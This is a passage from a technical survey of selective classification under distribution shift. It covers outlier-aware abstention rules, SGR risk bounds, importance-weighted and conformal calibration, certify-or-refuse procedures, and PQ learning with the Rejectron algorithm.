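with constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ that follow from $c_{\text{fn}}$, the limit on abstentions and the share of outliers. With $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ this is Chow's rule, and with $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$ it is pure outlier detection.

| Formulation | What the designer sets | Requires the share of outliers? |
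|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues, costs | a cost for each outcome | yes |
| Franc and colleagues, acceptance limits | minimum share of known-class inputs answered, maximum share of outliers answered | no |
| Franc and colleagues, precision limit | minimum share of known-class inputs answered, minimum share of known classes among the answers | yes |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | relative cost of answering an outlier, maximum share of abstentions | yes, or tuning on a realistic mix |

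Every row also requires $g(x)$, which depends on what the outliers look like. If the designer does without the share of outliers, the error rate being minimised leaves out answers on new classes. In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues required the classifier to answer at least 70% of known-class inputs and at most 20% of outliers. A pure outlier score gave 15.7% errors on known classes, a pure error score could not meet the limits, and the best combination gave 13.3%. But if a fifth of all inputs were outliers and the best combination answered exactly 70% of known-class inputs and 20% of outliers, 19% of all its answers would be wrong.

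Narasimhan and colleagues point out that SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the optimal rule adds them. The difference matters most when the classifier is confident about an outlier. As the softmax score approaches 1, SIRC's first factor approaches zero, so the outlier can rank among the inputs most likely to be accepted, no matter how unusual its features are. Under the optimal rule, a large enough density ratio leads to rejection even when the classifier is confident.

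### Estimating what outliers look like

Narasimhan and colleagues apply the optimal rule by plugging in estimates of its two parts, $r$ and $g$. One version uses only source data, with the softmax score as the estimate of $r$ and an existing outlier score as the estimate of $g$. The outlier score is a rough substitute for $g$, since a score such as the residual may rank outliers well without being a density ratio.

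The other version requires a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. A network learns to tell these from source data, which yields an estimate of how much more common each input is in the deployment sample. On inputs that are certainly not outliers, this ratio equals the sample's share of known-class inputs. If that share is 0.9 and some other input has a ratio of 1.9, then $g(x) = (1.9 - 0.9)/0.1 = 10$. (In their experiments, held-out source images stood in for the certain cases.)

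They tested both versions on a network for CIFAR-100, with half of the test inputs from new classes. The table gives the AURC when an answer on a new class counts three times as much as an ordinary mistake.

| Method | Outliers seen in training | Test outliers: house numbers | Test outliers: places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 0.307 | 0.338 |
| SIRC with residual | none | 0.258 | 0.333 |
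| Plug-in with residual | none | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Trained plug-in | same collection as in the test | 0.221 | 0.199 |
| Trained plug-in | random images | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| Trained plug-in | Open Images photographs | 0.315 | 0.182 |

The trained version does very well on places if it has seen similar outliers. Training on Open Images improves its results on places but makes it slightly worse than softmax on house numbers. A hospital that trains on deployment scans it collects this year is therefore protected against the kinds of outliers in those scans, but perhaps not against the ones that appear next year.

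Without outliers in training, the result depends on the choice of detector, because even the right formula can perform badly with a bad estimate of $g$. On ImageNet, the plug-in rule with the residual lowered the area from 0.218 to 0.149 for images of colon tissue, but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 for ImageNet-O. With another outlier score, based on the size of the features, the area for photographs of celebrities rose from 0.241 to 0.337.

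Gomes and Romanelli (2025), in *Optimal Zero-shot Regret Minimization for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that an informed choice of detectors requires samples from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. They propose a method that treats the detectors as black boxes and needs no such samples. It may limit the damage from a poor choice, but it cannot supply the missing information about the outliers.

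In their 2026 paper, Heng and Soh drop the separate outlier distribution. Their ideal score is $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_w$ covers every wrong answer, whether the true class is known or new. This simplifies the theory, but a practical difficulty remains because, unlike under covariate shift, the best order of two inputs depends on the proportion of outliers in the traffic. Suppose input A has a 20% chance of error and never occurs among outliers. Input B has a 5% chance of error if its class is known, but is twice as common among outliers as among known-class inputs. If outliers make up 1% of traffic, an answer on B is right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for A, so B should rank first. If outliers make up 20%, the figure for B falls to 63% and A should rank first.

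Heng and Soh's distance scores estimate $p_w$ from misclassified training examples, none of which belongs to a new class. Heng and Soh still report, in a supplementary test, that their methods also perform best on new classes. Perhaps inputs from new classes often resemble misclassified inputs from known classes, but the theory does not guarantee this.

### When answering less makes the answers worse

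Liang and colleagues show that raising the threshold to answer only the most confident inputs can backfire when new classes appear. They mixed the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with 17,256 natural photographs of other classes from OpenImage-O. EVA, their most accurate classifier, gets about 34% of this mixture wrong if it answers everything.

For seven of the ten scores tested on EVA, selective risk fell at first as coverage shrank, then rose again. Near zero coverage, it was almost as high as at full coverage, so the most confident answers were nearly as unreliable as the average answer. The exceptions were the paper's two margin scores and a score based on the distance to the nearest known examples.

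The table shows the AURC multiplied by 100, first averaged over coverage levels up to 10% and then over all levels.

| Classifier | Softmax, up to 10% | Margin, up to 10% | Softmax, all levels | Margin, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 13.1 | 1.04 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| ConvNext | 5.86 | 0.58 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNext | 7.44 | 0.59 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| VOLO | 2.54 | 1.30 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

At low coverage, EVA's average selective risk is 13.1% with softmax and about 1% with the confidence margin. The ordinary AURC, which averages over all coverage levels, does not show this difference. By that measure the two scores are nearly equal, and softmax is slightly better on two of the four classifiers.

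Liang and colleagues expect an image from a new class to produce no logit clearly above the rest, and so a small margin. Softmax can still rank such an image highly, for the same reason that it ranked photograph B above photograph A. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal might fit two known species about equally well and no others. If the network usually spreads a lot of probability over unlikely classes, that photograph can rank near the top.

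Softmax already performs poorly on source data, where EVA's average risk at low coverage was 3.2%, compared with 0.16% using the margin. New classes probably worsen this weakness. VOLO had the lowest softmax risk on clean data, 1.3%, and new classes hurt its performance least. On EVA, SIRC's risk of 15.8% was higher than that of softmax alone, although Liang and colleagues tuned SIRC on only a small sample.

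### Longer lists of labels

Heng and Soh argue that new classes are less of a worry with a vision-language model such as CLIP, because a user can add a label by typing it. With a large and adjustable list of labels, they say, most changes in practice are covariate shift. This is reasonable for sorting a photo collection, where a user who notices tractors can add "tractor" without retraining the model.

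Adding labels to CLIP's list works less well when nobody knows which label is missing. Heng and Soh could match the list to the classes in each collection they tested, but a hospital facing a new disease can't add its name until someone has identified it. Adding the name also doesn't teach CLIP what the disease looks like. If CLIP has never learned to recognise it, the longer list turns a new-class error into an ordinary misclassification, and the classifier should still abstain.

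Many systems also have good reasons to use a fixed list of classes. A screening programme needs one of a few decisions. A digital assistant can carry out only certain requests, and some users will make others, as in the CLINC test collection. Heng and Soh prefer EVA to CLIP on ImageNet because it is more accurate, but EVA has a fixed list of a thousand classes, and OpenImage-O shows that ordinary photographs easily fall outside it. Lengthening the list may also leave the harder cases, because once it covers the obvious classes, the missing ones are more likely to be closely related to those on it. Such classes were among the hardest new ones to reject in Xia and Bouganis's tests.

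## How the threshold and its guarantee fail, and what reweighting can restore

A score that ranks shifted inputs well still needs a threshold. Designers choose that threshold using calibration data from the source distribution, and any guarantee about the error rate depends on the same data. After a shift, the threshold and the guarantee can both be wrong, even if the classifier and its score work as well as before.

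The best-known method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee is Geifman and El-Yaniv's "Selection with Guaranteed Risk" (SGR). It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled calibration examples, a target selective risk $r^*$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$.

### How SGR chooses a threshold

SGR sorts the calibration examples by score and runs a binary search. It first tries the score of the middle example as the threshold, counts the errors among the examples that the classifier would answer, and calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the bound is below the target, SGR tries a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining examples, so that the classifier answers more. Otherwise it tries a higher one. After $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps only one threshold is left, and SGR returns it together with its bound. (The bound can exceed the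 target, for example if the highest scores belong to wrong answers.)

Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ calibration examples, of which $e$ are wrong. The bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely. SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of steps because each step computes another bound that could fail by chance. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the union bound).

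With 1,000 calibration examples there are ten steps, so a total failure probability of 5% leaves 0.5% for each. If one step accepts 500 examples with no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^{500} = 0.005$, and the bound $b$ is about 1.05%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the full 5% would be available and the bound would be 0.60%. If five of the 500 answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 1%, SGR's bound is 2.8%.

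The table gives the full results of the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, in which Geifman and El-Yaniv allowed a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Target | Risk, calibration half | Published bound | Risk, test half | Coverage, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 3.99% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
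| 5% | 4.54% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 6.00% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The published bounds look too tight for a failure probability of 0.1%. In the first row, the classifier answered about 3,911 calibration images and got 31 wrong. If its true error rate were 0.99%, it would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. Solving the equation above for 13 search steps gives a bound of about 1.5%, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence would require a higher threshold and lower coverage.

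The proof also has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on labels SGR has already used. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, avoid this by fixing a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. They work down the list from a planned starting point and stop at the first threshold that fails. Because the order is fixed, they don't have to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds.

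### Where the proof needs matching distributions

The guarantee depends on the accepted calibration examples being independent draws from $P_g$, the source distribution restricted to inputs that the classifier answers. The number of errors among them then follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the selective risk on $P_g$, which is the quantity the guarantee bounds.

In deployment the inputs come from $Q$. The bound still holds for the selective risk on $P$, but the operator needs the risk on $Q$, which the calculation doesn't include. More calibration data from $P$ can't fix this. With 50,000 accepted examples and no errors, the bound would fall to about 0.01%, even if a fifth of the answers in deployment were wrong.

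However, only the accepted inputs have to match. If a shift adds inputs that all score below the threshold, coverage falls but the bound on selective risk still holds.

Jaeger and colleagues tested SGR on CIFAR-100 photographs with increasing amounts of artificial corruption. They used scores from ConfidNet, an additional network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. They set a target risk of 15% and chose thresholds on 1,000 clean images, using several values of $\delta$. On clean test images, the risk exceeded the target by a negligible amount or not at all. On corrupted images, the guarantees failed, beginning with the least cautious values of $\delta$. The paper shows the size of the excess only in a plot with a logarithmic scale, so it is hard to tell exactly how far the risk exceeded the target.

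Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a smaller $\delta$ might counteract some expected level of shift. A smaller $\delta$ does add a margin, but its size depends on the amount of calibration data, not on the shift. With a 15% target and 500 accepted examples, SGR tolerates about 11% observed errors at $\delta = 5\%$ and 9% at $\delta = 0.05\%$. With 50,000 accepted examples, the figures are 14.6% and 14.4%, so the smaller $\delta$ adds almost no protection.

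### Weighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, old calibration data can still be useful because the correct label for each input hasn't changed. Importance weighting applies the earlier formula for selective risk under covariate shift to the calibration set, weighting each example in proportion to its density ratio $w(x)$. In the earlier clinic example, where the share of dense breasts doubles from 34% to 68%, each dense scan counts as 2 and each other scan as 0.48. The weighted error rate is about 3%, and calculating it requires no labeled scans from the clinic.

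The price is a less precise estimate, since a few examples now carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For this clinic, 1,000 answered calibration scans provide about as much information after weighting as 660 unweighted ones. If scans of dense breasts made up 2% of the calibration scans and 50% of the clinic's, the 20 dense-breast calibration scans would each have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be only 78. With 78 error-free answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000. These figures are only a guide, because the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted errors.

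Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to keep an exact guarantee with weights. Ordinary conformal prediction of a quantity measures how far the model's predictions were from the truth on calibration data, then makes each new interval wide enough to cover about 90% of those errors. The weighted version gives the error on calibration example $i$ the probability

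$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The remaining probability, $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, goes to an infinitely large error. If a new input alone accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, a 90% interval is therefore infinitely wide. In effect, the method abstains on inputs for which the calibration data contain too little evidence.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some values of two variables became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% of the time with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%. Coverage with weighting varied more from split to split than ordinary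 coverage did without the shift. Running the unweighted method on a random subset of size $\hat n$, the effective sample size, reproduced that variation, so the variation was due to the smaller effective sample.

### Estimating the density ratio

In practice the designer rarely knows the ratio. The usual approach, described earlier for outliers, is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it says with probability $\hat p(x)$ that an input comes from the target, the estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. With equal numbers of source and target examples, a probability of 0.8 means that the input is four times as common in the target. (With unequal numbers, all the weights are off by the same factor, which cancels.)

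On the wing sections, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones, with 91.0% of the intervals containing the true value. But this was an easy case, because there were only five variables and one of the two methods for estimating the ratio, logistic regression, assumes exactly the kind of shift that Tibshirani and colleagues had created. The other method, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the target, which gives an infinite weight, so they had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

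*KMM-CP* (2026) explains why this problem arises where source data are scarce. In those regions, small errors in $\hat p$ change the weights greatly. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, 0.99 gives 99 and 0.999 gives 999, so one calibration example can outweigh all the others. Limiting the weights prevents this but undercounts inputs that have become much more common.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses an older compromise, raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. In the example with 20 dense scans, taking square roots reduces their weights from 25 to 5 and raises the effective sample size from 78 to 640. But the dense scans then make up 12.5% of the weighted sample instead of 50%, so the estimated risk is correct for neither the source nor the target. The best exponent depends on things the designer doesn't know, including how severe the shift is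 and how accurate the estimated ratio is. The compromise may be acceptable when training a model, where the aim is a good average result, but it gives up the threshold's guarantee.

The formal results have the same limits. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control to weighted data with an allowance for chance that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Its proof assumes the ratio is known. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the method of Tibshirani and colleagues also needs an exact or well-approximated ratio.

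Knowing the cause of a shift can make the ratio much easier to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts life expectancy from thousands of genetic measurements, used in a population with a different mix of ancestries. If only that mix has changed, the weight depends on ancestry alone, and the designer doesn't have to compare the distributions of all the genetic measurements. Similarly, a clinic that differs only in its share of patients with dense breasts could supply that share instead of its images. This works only if the distribution of images within each density group is unchanged.

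### From all inputs to answered inputs

Weighted conformal prediction controls an error rate over all inputs, but a selective classifier needs a limit on errors among its answers. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to this case. Their method selects which inputs to answer from a batch of $m$ new ones.

Their method gives each new input an e-value, a non-negative number $E$ that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[L E] \leq 1$, where $L$ is the unknown loss from answering. The classifier may answer a set of $a$ inputs if each of them has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha a)$, where $\alpha$ is the target risk. It follows that

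$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{\text{answered}} L_j \;\leq\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j E_j,$$

and the right side is at most $\alpha$ on average.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the e-values can be computed by counting errors. Suppose there are 999 calibration examples, and a threshold would release wrong answers on 9 of them. Bai and Jin count the new input as one more error, which makes 10 errors in 1,000 examples and gives an e-value of 1,000/10 = 100. If the threshold also accepts 50 of 100 new inputs, a 2% target requires an e-value of 100/(0.02 × 50) = 100, so the classifier may answer all 50. Released errors make up an estimated 1% of all inputs and answers make up 50%, so the estimated selective risk is 2%. Under covariate shift, each calibration error is counted according to its weight. The share of answered inputs needs no correction because it comes from the new batch.

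With the true ratio, this guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. But it applies to an average over calibration sets and batches, so in one respect it is weaker than SGR's guarantee that a particular threshold is probably safe. With an estimated ratio, Bai and Jin prove the guarantee only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimate converges to the true ratio. They also describe an adjusted version that needs either accurate weights or an accurate model of each input's error risk, but not both. That result also holds only in the limit, and a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans can't tell how close it is to that limit.

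### Certificates that can refuse

The procedure in *Certify or Refuse* is for operators who need a minimum coverage as well as a limit on selective risk. It returns either a threshold certified to meet both requirements or a refusal.

The first step is to replace the ratio that defines selective risk with an average, which is easier to bound. The risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the source average of $w(x)\,g(x)\,(\ell - \alpha)$ is zero or less. With a 10% limit, each wrong answer adds 0.9 times the example's weight, and each right answer subtracts 0.1 times the weight.

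To estimate the weights, the designer divides the inputs into cells in advance and assumes that the density ratio is constant within each cell. A cell's weight is its share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample. The procedure then tests the risk on other labelled source data, with a safety margin for errors in the weights, and tests coverage on unlabelled target inputs. It certifies a threshold only if both tests pass.

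Estimating the weights made certificates much rarer. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version that knew the true ratio issued certificates in 583, while the version with estimated weights did so in only 8. Neither certified a threshold that broke a limit. A simpler rule, which treated its estimates as exact, certified a threshold in all 1,024 settings and failed significantly more often than permitted in 662 of them.

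In one setting, the procedure needed 16,384 examples to certify a threshold every time with known ratios and 1,048,576 with estimated ones, 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other ways, so estimation doesn't account for all of the difference. Smaller cells make a constant ratio within each cell more plausible, but they require even more examples. With about a million examples, the procedure certified a threshold every time with 4 cells, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

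The simulations also showed that the ordinary effective sample size can be a poor guide to how much labelled data is needed. Across 640 cases, its rank correlation with the number of examples needed was 0.03. A similar measure of how uneven the weights are, calculated only over answered inputs, had a correlation of 0.94, although this fell to 0.50 in a second family of simulations. Leaving out unanswered inputs makes sense because even a huge weight on an input doesn't affect the estimated selective risk if the classifier abstains on it.

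The procedure was also tested on real data, with calibration questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and deployment questions about news articles from NewsQA. The requirement was to answer at least 60% of the news questions with at most 10% errors. For both language models tested, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the procedure certified no threshold in any of the 1,000 trials. A later check against the correct answers indicated that Llama could answer only about 5% of the questions within the error limit and DeepSeek about 21%, so certifying no threshold was right and more calibration data would not have helped. The simpler rule certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of trials, and 27.8% of the answers it released were wrong.

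A refusal can't protect an operator from a false assumption about the cells. In another simulation, the density ratio rose and fell with the error rate within cells. The procedure then certified thresholds that violated the limits, and its output showed no sign of the violation.

### Reweighting by class

Under class-prior shift, the weight depends on the label instead of the input. Each calibration example from class $y$ gets the weight $q(y)/p(y)$, the frequency of that class in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data. This method needs only one number per class instead of a density ratio over all possible images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits the conformal version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

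If cancer became twice as common in the German screening programme, each cancer would have a weight of 2 and each healthy woman a weight of 0.99. The 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged normal would then count as 90, and the selective risk would rise from 1.7 to 3.5 in 10,000.

Weighting by inputs would give the wrong answer here, because it would correct how often scans with the faint shadow appear but still use the old probability that they show cancer. The designer therefore has to know which kind of shift has occurred, and a change in the unlabelled inputs may be consistent with either kind.

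If the change is a class-prior shift, the new class frequencies can be estimated from unlabelled data. Suppose the software flags 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy scans, and at a new site it flags 6% of all scans. The cancer rate there is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 5.2%, the estimate drops to 0.9%. For a rare class, a small error in the rates measured on calibration data can change the weights a lot.

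### What the repairs cost on CLINC

Priye and colleagues compared several repairs on CLINC, the collection of requests to a digital assistant. Their default target is 90% precision, which is the share of answers that are right, or one minus the selective risk. In one test, they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's supported list to 30%, and precision with the old threshold fell to 75.3%.

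They also simulated conditional shift by turning a fraction of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. The table shows the results of each repair. The coverage figures include runs in which the system never answered because it could certify nothing.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% unsupported requests | reweighting, true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
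| 30% unsupported requests | reweighting, estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | recalibration on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift, 10% severity | recalibration on new labels | no answers | 0% |

Reweighting with the true frequencies met the target, but the assistant then answered fewer than half of the requests. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because more of the requests had no supported answer. The rest probably reflects the smaller calibration sample. This repair used rejection sampling, which discards calibration examples at random until the mix matches the target distribution. With 6.25% unsupported requests in the original data, only about 208 of every 1,000 examples would remain. Weighting all 1,000 would give an effective sample size of about 510, but the examples left after rejection sampling are an ordinary sample from the target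 distribution, so the exact binomial bound still applies.

With estimated ratios, coverage was higher, but precision missed the target because 13.3% of the answers were wrong. An operator who looked only at coverage would prefer this version.

Both versions also relied on calibration data that already contained unsupported requests. Reweighting cannot account for a new class if the calibration data contain no examples of it.

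### When only new labels help

Reweighting can't correct conditional shift. If the same inputs arrive as often as before, every density ratio is 1, and the weighted calibration set is identical to the old one. After the change of grading rules described earlier, for example, the old labels for borderline lesions are wrong, and someone has to label those lesions again.

New labels restored precision at 5% severity but left coverage at about half. At 10% severity, no run could certify any threshold, probably because the simulated errors were among the classifier's most confident answers, so raising the threshold didn't remove them. New labels show that the old ranking no longer works, but a better ranking requires a new score or classifier.

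The number of labels needed depends mainly on how far the true selective risk is below the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true risk is 5%, an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate of at most 10% errors with 95% confidence requires 179 labelled answers, of which at most 11 can be wrong. Certifying each of 50 groups separately requires 450 labelled answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true risk is 9%.

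A high precision target can therefore rule out most answers even without a shift. When Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses software tools, they could certify 79% of its choices at a target of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%.

Someone also has to notice the change before asking for new labels, and small changes in the error rate are hard to detect. Among 100 labelled answers, a rise in selective risk from 5% to 7.5% adds two or three mistakes on average, which could easily be chance. Priye and colleagues built a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals 40 times. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. In the other cases, the assistant would have kept answering with the old threshold.

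## What can be guaranteed when inputs change arbitrarily

Reweighting calibration data helps only with inputs that also occur in the source. Since 2020, theorists have studied which guarantees still hold when the inputs may change in any way, as long as the correct label for each input stays the same. The target may consist entirely of inputs that never occur in the source, and an adversary may have chosen them.

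### Why a classifier that must always answer can fail

Suppose a hospital trained its software on lung scans from before 2019. Two rules that agree on every one of those scans can give opposite labels to a scan with signs of COVID-19, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either rule. If the deployment data contains only such scans, the software may get all of them wrong.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes another kind of failure, which doesn't require unfamiliar inputs. Even a very accurate classifier makes some mistakes. A spammer who finds one explicit image that passes a filter can send it repeatedly, and the filter's error rate on that traffic is 100%. A confidence score doesn't help if the classifier is confident in its mistake, because the score depends only on the single image and the repetition is visible only across the batch. Goldwasser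 and colleagues therefore argue that a learner needs both the option to abstain and a sample of unlabelled target inputs.

### PQ learning

They call their framework PQ learning, after the source distribution $P$ and the target distribution $Q$. The learner receives $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target inputs. It also knows a class $C$ of candidate rules, one of which, $f^*$, gives the correct label for every input in both distributions. It must return a classifier $f$ and an abstention rule $g$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples,

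$$\Pr_P[g(X)=0] + \Pr_Q[f(X)\neq f^*(X) \text{ and } g(X)=1] \leq \varepsilon.$$

In words, the classifier rarely abstains on source inputs and rarely releases a wrong answer on target inputs.

The guarantee limits abstentions on the source, even though the operator cares about the target, because no fixed limit on target abstentions is possible. If every target input is unfamiliar, the classifier should abstain on all of them. The source limit rules out the trivial solution of never answering. It also keeps the target abstention rate to at most the source abstention rate plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose 10% of target inputs are new and the rest come from the source. A classifier that abstains on 1% of source inputs then abstains on at most 11% of target inputs.

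The error limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all target inputs, so it is weaker than a limit on selective risk. If wrong answers make up 2% of target inputs and coverage is 4%, half of the answers are wrong.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches for rules that fit the training data as well as $f$ does but disagree with it on the target:

1. Find a rule $f$ in $C$ that fits all the training examples. Every answer the system gives will come from $f$.
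2. Among the rules in $C$ that also fit all the training examples, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $f$ on the most target inputs not yet rejected.
3. If $c$ and $f$ disagree on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, abstain wherever they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The correct rule $f^*$ is in $C$ and fits the training data. If $f$ still gave wrong answers on more than $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, $f^*$ would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and step 2 would find either $f^*$ or a rule that disagrees more. So when the algorithm stops, wrong answers make up at most $\varepsilon$ of the sample, although nobody has labelled any target inputs. Each round rejects more than $\varepsilon$ of the sample, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Every $c$ agrees with $f$ on all the training examples, so Rejectron never rejects any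 of them and is therefore unlikely to reject many new inputs from the source.

An ordinary training procedure can carry out step 2 if it always finds the rule with the fewest errors. The designer builds an artificial data set with $n+1$ copies of each training example, labelled by $f$, and one copy of each remaining target input, given the opposite of $f$'s label. Because of the extra copies, disagreeing with $f$ on even one training example adds more errors than it could avoid on the target inputs, so the rule with the fewest errors on this data set is the $c$ that step 2 requires.

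### A cut-off on a line

Suppose $C$ contains all cut-offs on a measurement, as in the blood-marker example. The source produces negative examples below 0.3, positive examples above 0.4 and nothing in between. Every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4 fits the training data, and the learner picks 0.35.

Of 1,000 target inputs, 600 resemble the source and 400 are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4. If the true cut-off is 0.32, a classifier that always answers misclassifies the 120 inputs between 0.32 and 0.35. The table shows what Rejectron does when $\varepsilon = 5\%$.

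| Round | Alternative cut-off | Disagreements with $f$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 200 of 1,000 | abstain from 0.30 to 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 200 of 1,000 | abstain from 0.35 to 0.40 |
| 3 | none | 0 | stop |

The classifier now answers 600 inputs and gets all of them right, wherever the true cut-off lies.

If only 40 of the 1,000 inputs had fallen in the gap, 20 on each side of 0.35, no alternative would have disagreed on more than 2% of the sample. Rejectron would have stopped at once and answered every input, with at most 20 errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free learner would abstain throughout the gap in both cases.

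Abstaining wherever the candidates disagree is merely cautious for cut-offs, but it can be useless for other classes. Suppose the correct rule labels an input positive if it lies inside some unknown interval, and every training example is negative. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring training points, so only the training points themselves have certain labels. The target sample helps identify the gaps in which to abstain. If both samples came from one distribution, their points would be shuffled together, and the chance that the next 20 points from any given place all belong to the target sample would be about one in a million. A gap with 20 target points therefore suggests that the distributions differ there, and abstaining in that gap rejects almost no source data.

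### The bound and the i.i.d. assumption

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of source inputs and releases wrong answers on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of target inputs, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of each sample and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. The algorithm runs with its tolerance $\varepsilon$ set to $\varepsilon^*$. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class $C$ is. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in $C$ can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, $d = 1$ because no cut-off can label a lower point positive and a higher one negative.

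Even for cut-offs, the bound requires a lot of data. With $\delta = 5\%$ and 10,000 examples in each sample, it allows abstentions on up to 9.4% of the source and wrong answers on up to 18.7% of the target. With a million examples in each, these limits fall to 1.1% and 2.2%. When training and target data match, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a 1% error takes on the order of $100d$ examples instead of $10{,}000d$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some classes no PQ learner can avoid the slower rate.

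The theorem shows that some guarantees are possible without the i.i.d. assumption, even when source and target do not overlap. In a second version, the target inputs need not come from a distribution. An adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm can replace any number of inputs in a test batch, and the theorem bounds both the errors on that batch and the abstentions on inputs the adversary left unchanged.

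The guarantee still requires training examples that are independent draws from one distribution, and it fails under conditional shift. It also applies only to the target that supplied the unlabelled sample, so if the inputs change again, the operator needs a new sample and has to rerun the algorithm. The guarantee does not ensure useful coverage, since a system that abstains on the whole target can satisfy it.

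### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the slower rate by going back to Chow's fixed cost per abstention, which they call $\alpha$. A wrong answer costs 1. For each set of target inputs on which the classifier might abstain, their method calculates the highest total cost that any rule consistent with the training data could cause, and it picks the set for which this worst case is lowest. (It may also abstain with some probability.) The expected average cost is at most

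$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where TV is the total variation distance.

In the cut-off example, the distance is 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.3$, abstaining on the whole gap gives a loss of 0.12 per input, while answering everything could give a loss of 0.20, so the method abstains. With $\alpha = 0.6$, abstaining would give a loss of 0.24, so the method answers all 1,000 inputs. At most 200 of those answers are wrong, because the true cut-off can't be both below and above 0.35.

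With 10,000 examples in each sample, the last term of the bound is only 0.003 for cut-offs. The method achieves this improvement because it minimises one combined objective and doesn't have to limit source abstentions separately.

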